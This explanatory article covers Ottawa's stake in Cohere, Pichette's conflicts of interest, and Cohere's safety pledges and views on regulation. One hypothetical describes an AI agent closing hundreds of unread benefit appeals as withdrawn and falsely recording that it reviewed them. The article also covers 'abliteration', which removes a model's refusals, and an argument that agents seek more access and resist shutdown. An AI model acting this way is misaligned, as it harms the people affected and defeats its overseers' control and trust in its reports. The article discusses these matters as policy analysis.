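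Cohere's history lends some support to his point about pension plans. PSP Investments led the 2024 round and CPP Investments has also invested, so Canadian pension money was available to the company. Neither is among the investors named for the Series E. They may have declined, or they may still join before the round closes.

Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, was more concerned with what Canada would get for the money. On X, she asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, and what guarantees would keep its technology and operations in the country. She also asked what would happen if Cohere were sold or missed its targets.

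The government's first argument for investing in Cohere is that Canada needs control over AI. Carney announced the investment at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, on the first day of a summit with the European Union and hours after releasing Canada's first national security strategy in more than 20 years. He said that very few companies and countries held the most powerful AI systems, and that Canada is sovereign only if it can build and govern AI on its own terms. He argued that a larger Cohere would let more businesses and governments decide where their sensitive data goes and who can see it. In June, an American order had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, which showed the risk of depending on another country's AI.

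Carney also argued that if Cohere does well, "all Canadians will have a share in that success". Buying shares has that advantage over a grant, but shareholders also bear losses. If Cohere's value fell back to its 2025 level, a 4.5 per cent stake would be worth about C$440 million, well under a third of what Ottawa paid. Some investors protect themselves with preferred shares, which pay them back first if someone buys the company cheaply. Whether Ottawa has that protection is not public.

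Evan Solomon, the AI minister, argued that founders should be able to build a globally successful company without moving abroad. Later in November he discussed the policy on BetaKit's podcast. Soltys (2026) introduced the discussion in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, describing the government's measures as partly an attempt to avoid more losses like Taalas and Tenstorrent, AI chip companies that had started in Canada. Solomon said it was his job to give such companies reasons to stay.

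The best answer to Chambers is that a pension fund invests for a return and has no reason to bargain for Canadian jobs or a Toronto office, so private money could have filled the round without securing either. This answer is only partial. Cohere had already said in April that it would remain Canadian-owned and keep its headquarters in Canada, so Ottawa may have paid for some promises that Cohere would have kept anyway.

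The argument about control is weaker on the public evidence. A ministry can keep control of its data as a customer, without owning shares. Shares matter for decisions about the company itself, such as a sale or a move abroad, but a 4.5 per cent shareholder normally cannot block those unless it has negotiated a veto, a special class of share or a right to buy the company's technology. If Ottawa has any of these, Carney's case is much stronger than the size of the stake suggests.

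The Canada Development Investment Corporation, which negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre. Outsiders can estimate the size of the stake from the published valuation, but they can't work out what rights come with it. The corporation may have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping some of the terms private, since the other investors have their own terms to protect. It could still say whether the government can stop a sale without publishing the whole contract.

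Canadian venture capitalists who spoke to Scott (2026) had similar questions about which milestones Cohere had to meet and what control the deal gave Ottawa. In *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, published on BetaKit, Scott wrote that technology leaders had publicly celebrated the investment, while policy specialists doubted that the government should pick winners or bet so much on one company. Scott thought it was probably the largest federal equity investment ever made in a single private technology company. It was three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, a federal fund with a similar purpose.

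Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, raised a different problem, saying Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Each role gives the government a reason to perform another one badly. As a shareholder, it gains when Cohere wins federal contracts, even if a competitor's product is better, and it loses if a new rule makes Cohere's models more expensive to build. Solomon has told BetaKit that Ottawa will take stakes in other technology companies after Cohere, which would extend these conflicts to them.

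The investment should not have been a surprise. Industry minister Mélanie Joly had said a year earlier, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion", and the AI strategy published in the summer of 2026 confirmed that the government would buy stakes in promising firms.

### Patrick Pichette at the committee

Patrick Pichette, who had urged Ottawa to back Cohere, was by then working for the government. In September Carney chose him to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is supposed to modernise government services, speed up the public service's use of AI and direct federal purchasing towards Canadian technology companies. Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, had been a director of Cohere and a partner at Inovia Capital, one of Cohere's main investors.

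On 19 November, Conservative members of the House of Commons government operations committee asked Pichette whether he stood to gain from federal support for Cohere. He said that he had left Cohere's board when he took the job and had had no contact with the company since. He had also stepped away from Inovia, and said he had played no part in its latest investment.

Pichette still had money in Inovia's investments. He told the committee that these would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks". In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what is bought or sold, so that the owner cannot favour a particular holding. Pichette had by then been in the job without a blind trust for about two months, including the day Ottawa announced its stake.

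A blind trust is also less useful for stakes in venture capital funds. Once a trustee starts trading ordinary shares, the owner may no longer know what he owns. But fund stakes are hard to sell, and Pichette knows which companies Inovia had backed when he left. He told MPs he had no idea whether the firm was still invested in Cohere. But McIntyre pointed out in the same story that three weeks earlier Cohere had named Inovia as an investor in the Series E.

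Pichette acknowledged that he had known over the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment. He therefore accepted a job directing federal technology purchases knowing that the government might soon become a part-owner of a company in which he had a financial interest. His knowledge of the talks does not show that he influenced them, and the Canada Development Investment Corporation, not his agency, negotiated the deal.

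Conservative MP Dan Mazier asked about Pichette's November 2025 submission to the AI strategy task force. The submission recommended making Cohere a national champion. Pichette had joined the company's board that year. His advice may have been sincere, and many people with no money in Cohere agreed with it, but he stood to profit if Ottawa followed it.

The main conflict of interest at Pichette's agency concerns future contracts. Cohere sells AI to governments, and Pichette's job is to get the government to use more AI and buy more of it from Canadian companies. He said he would stay out of any business involving Cohere and leave those decisions to the agency's new chief operating officer. But a chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, so that officer would be judging bids from Cohere and its competitors while working for a man who had publicly recommended one of the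 bidders. Someone outside the agency could make the decisions without that conflict.

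## What Cohere has promised and argued on AI safety and regulation

Between the federal investment and Pichette's appearance before MPs, Canada and Cohere signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international pledge. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026, and McIntyre covered it in a briefing the next day.

Hemmadi did most of The Logic's reporting on Cohere's earlier safety promises. The Paris Call briefing is McIntyre's only Cohere story that is mainly about safety. She has also written short items on AI oversight and harm that are not mainly about Cohere. Her 13 October briefing covered a call by dozens of Canadian researchers for global oversight of AI, and her 4 December briefing covered a US judge's order to release ChatGPT records in litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

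### The Paris Call

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list was still open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies, without explanation.

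The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The firmest promises concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Developers commit to disclose these models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. They make a looser promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could refuse outside testing and argue that it had kept its promise.

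All the signatories commit in general terms to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but on the details they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That could become the strongest clause, but only where a government has such standards.

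Stanciuc noted that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) similarly noted that the signatories had not explained how it would be enforced.

The limit on the shutdown promise matters a great deal for Cohere because the promise does not cover models in private deployment, which run on the customer's own machines. In *Can AI Do Good?*, an interview in the May 2026 issue of Maclean's, Frosst said of the technology Cohere supplies to customers, "We can't shut it off or see what data comes in and out." Cohere can stop its own training runs and the models it hosts, but only the customer can switch off a privately deployed copy. If something went badly wrong with a ministry's copy, Cohere would not know unless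 the ministry reported it.

It is also unclear how much of the pledge applies to Cohere. The declaration does not define a frontier model, and Cohere has built its business on models smaller than its rivals'.

### Earlier promises

Cohere signed a series of voluntary commitments over three years. In September 2023 it joined a set of "responsible AI" pledges at the White House (Axios, 2023). Later that month it signed Canada's own code (Hemmadi, 2023, *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*). It then joined a pledge at the Seoul AI Summit (Hemmadi, 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*) and an industry group called the Trusted Tech Alliance (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere, Microsoft, among firms launching group promising trustworthy tech*). The federal investment in Cohere also came with a condition.

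| Date | Commitment | What Cohere agreed to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Canada's generative AI code | Assess how people could misuse its systems, test them for weaknesses and share guidance with the companies that use them | Nobody; the code is non-binding |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Set thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy the model if it cannot reduce them | Nobody; the pledge is voluntary |
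| February 2026 | Trusted Tech Alliance | Develop products securely, put them through independent or national risk assessments and disclose vulnerabilities | Nobody; members verify their own compliance |
| October 2026 | Condition of the federal investment | Continue its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | The federal government, which could presumably hold back later payments |

Under the 2023 code, developers whose tools are publicly available must also commission outside audits before release, disclose the kinds of data they trained on, and offer a free way to detect AI-made content, starting with audio and video. Cohere has to do this only if a model sold to businesses counts as publicly available.

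Ottawa meant the code to fill the gap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have created binding rules. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Two days before the code's launch, 45 organisations and academics had criticised it in an open letter, comparing it to "a statement of principles". Shopify, Canada's largest technology company, refused to sign the code.

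The Seoul pledge has the most demanding terms, because it could require Cohere to abandon a model. Cohere published its risk management framework, the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, in February 2025. It focuses on harms that Cohere considers likely when businesses use its models, including malicious use and inaccurate or biased output. A company that sets its own thresholds and judges its own test results can still release a model that an outsider would have stopped.

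Cohere has also published safety research. In a statement to the US Senate, it described its research lab's work on evaluating models and on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. The lab had supported more than 25 papers in a year. Those papers may well help others make models safer, but they don't replace a report on whether Cohere's own products meet its commitments.

The Trusted Tech Alliance is mostly about whether customers can rely on a supplier. Microsoft president Brad Smith presented it as a response to countries' concern about digital sovereignty, and acknowledged at the launch that Cohere and the other members were effectively checking themselves. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services are also members, so Cohere shares the "trusted" label with the American companies it wants governments to depend on less.

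The condition on the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI, is the only one of these promises tied to funding. It adds little that is new, since The Logic's *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments* had already reported that Cohere would work with the institute and its British counterpart on the technology's risks. The published condition does not give the institute a right to test Cohere's models before release or to publish what it finds.

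Frosst also made a commitment about military use in his Maclean's interview. Cohere had signed agreements with the defence companies TKMS and Hanwha to integrate its technology into submarines for the Canadian military, and the magazine asked whether it had any red lines. Frosst said that Canada's government had decided a machine should make no autonomous decision "in a lethal environment", and that Cohere agreed. He described its product as administrative software. Cohere can write such a limit into a contract, but in a private deployment it relies on the customer to observe it.

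### Data security and model safety

Cohere sells data security, which keeps outsiders away from a customer's files. A system can have data security without model safety, which concerns what the model does with the files and tools it is allowed to use.

Suppose a ministry installs an AI agent on servers with no internet connection and tells it to clear a backlog of benefit appeals by Friday. The agent finds that it can close a case by marking it as withdrawn, so it does this to several hundred appeals it has not read and records that it reviewed them all. The people who filed them lose their appeals, but the ministry still passes its security audit because no file has left the building and no hacker has got in.

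Frosst gave his own definition of safety in June 2026, at a Cohere-sponsored AI safety school for young researchers. "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it," he said, according to Romanska (2026), in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI*. The preamble is the set of standing instructions that whoever deploys a model gives it before users start typing. Frosst opposed training a developer's norms into the model, because customers' needs differ. A private business might want to block hacking on its network, while a national security agency might need a model that can hack to test its own defences.

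Frosst's approach has the practical advantage that a customer can read and change a preamble, but can't easily inspect values that a developer has trained into a model. His definition would also catch the dishonest agent, provided the ministry had told it to read every appeal and keep honest records.

It works much less well when the person writing the preamble is the danger. A criminal with a copy of the model could instruct it to break into a hospital's network, and a model trained only to obey would try. Cohere's terms of use might forbid this, but the company couldn't detect it on someone else's computers. Some limits have to be in the model itself, even though people with the right skills can remove them.

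McIntyre's reporting on the Aisle acquisition falls mainly on the security side of this distinction.

### Who should write the rules

Gomez has supported regulation for years while objecting to some versions of it. In September 2023 he told Axios that companies like his welcomed governments' early thinking about rules, and that businesses selling AI to other businesses needed different rules from those serving consumers. In June 2026, after the G7 leaders met AI executives, he told Fortune (2026) that they largely agreed democratic countries should coordinate on standards and regulation. The magazine also published his own article that month, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026), with the leaders' choice described in its headline as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom".

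Gomez set out his position at more length on 13 September in an essay on Cohere's website, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He accused the biggest Silicon Valley labs of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules. He said the exemption would let them dictate safety standards and the pace of development to everyone else, and he called this a cartel.

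Gomez's main example comes from finance. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The companies whose bonds they rated also paid them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, Gomez wrote, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities their top rating. He also cited a 1985 European exemption for carmakers, who had argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were so complex and safety-critical.

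The comparison is a good warning against letting the largest developers choose their own inspectors, but it is less convincing as a description of what they asked for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press's September 2026 report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Such a waiver is much less than permission to write the rules for an industry. Gomez still has reason to worry that safety talks could turn into agreements about how fast to release products, and that Cohere, as a smaller competitor, would have to accept the results.

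The rating agencies are also an awkward example for Cohere because they failed partly by depending on the companies they judged. Pledges that members verify themselves have a worse version of the same problem. The obvious remedy is an evaluator that developers neither choose nor pay, with the power to inspect models. Canada has at least supported more oversight in principle. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada was among 20 countries that called for stronger oversight during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, while the US rejected any push to regulate.

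### Open-weight models and distillation

Cohere sided with several tech giants in July 2026, when it signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* that the letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories argued that open-weight models make AI cheaper and give users more control.

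Anthropic did not sign the letter. One disagreement was over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, for example to make a cheaper model that imitates a powerful one. US officials had accused some Chinese developers of copying American technology this way. The letter's signatories called distillation a "widely used technique" and wanted the law, not new restrictions, to deal with unlawful uses. An Anthropic executive called it "IP theft and industrial espionage".

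Both descriptions can be accurate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which isn't theft. Secretly collecting answers from a competitor's model in breach of its terms is different, and lawsuits may be little use against a company in another country. The cheaper model can also be less safe, because it can pick up the original's abilities without all its safeguards.

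Four months later, Cohere and the other Paris signatories acknowledged a related risk, "abliteration", which means altering a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They said developers should address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but did not say how. The problem is hard because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Frosst, Gomez and catastrophic risk

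Frosst doubts that language models will ever match human intelligence. In the May 2026 Maclean's interview, he said that "auto-regressive sequence models", which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have fundamental limitations and won't lead to artificial general intelligence. He expected that in ten years, the arrival of AI would look similar to the arrival of the personal computer. He also said that much of the alarm about AI came from people trying to raise large sums of money.

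The following month, at the safety school, he dismissed as unrealistic the idea that machines could escape their servers or become self-aware. He was more concerned about energy use, misinformation and widening wealth gaps. The best reason to give those harms priority is that they don't require any breakthrough.

Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Frosst much of what he knows about research and hired him at Google Brain, disagrees. Hinton thinks language models can lead to general intelligence, and has warned that machines might eventually decide they no longer need people. The argument applies even to machines that aren't self-aware. An agent with a long task has to set itself intermediate goals, and almost any task would be easier with more access, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. If developers can't reliably control what such an agent pursues, greater ability makes it harder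 to stop. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in testimony to a parliamentary committee, published by the House of Commons. He urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil because it could overpower even the country's national security apparatus.

Frosst's point about money applies to some of the people who give these warnings, but not to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Frosst also sometimes jokes that Hinton has never built a language model. Neither the joke nor the point about money settles whether the warnings are correct.

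Events since those interviews have counted against Frosst's view. Reporting on the Paris Call in November, BetaKit noted that rogue agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. This shows agents causing trouble beyond the systems they were supposed to work in, though not that a model has become self-aware or escaped by copying itself. BetaKit also wrote that AI had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in recent months and could complete sophisticated plans in the real world. Frosst could still be right that language models will fall short of people in some important way, but any fundamental limits are further off than his comparison with the personal computer implied.

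Gomez has been more careful than Frosst. In June, on Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), he discussed whether AI had already reached general intelligence and talked about reliance on a handful of AI companies as potentially the industry's biggest risk. In his September essay he wrote that he did not downplay the dangers, and that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". That warning has held up better than Frosst's reassurance. It also suited Cohere, which was about to buy a cybersecurity business. It leaves open what Gomez thinks should happen if a model becomes too capable for its developer to control.
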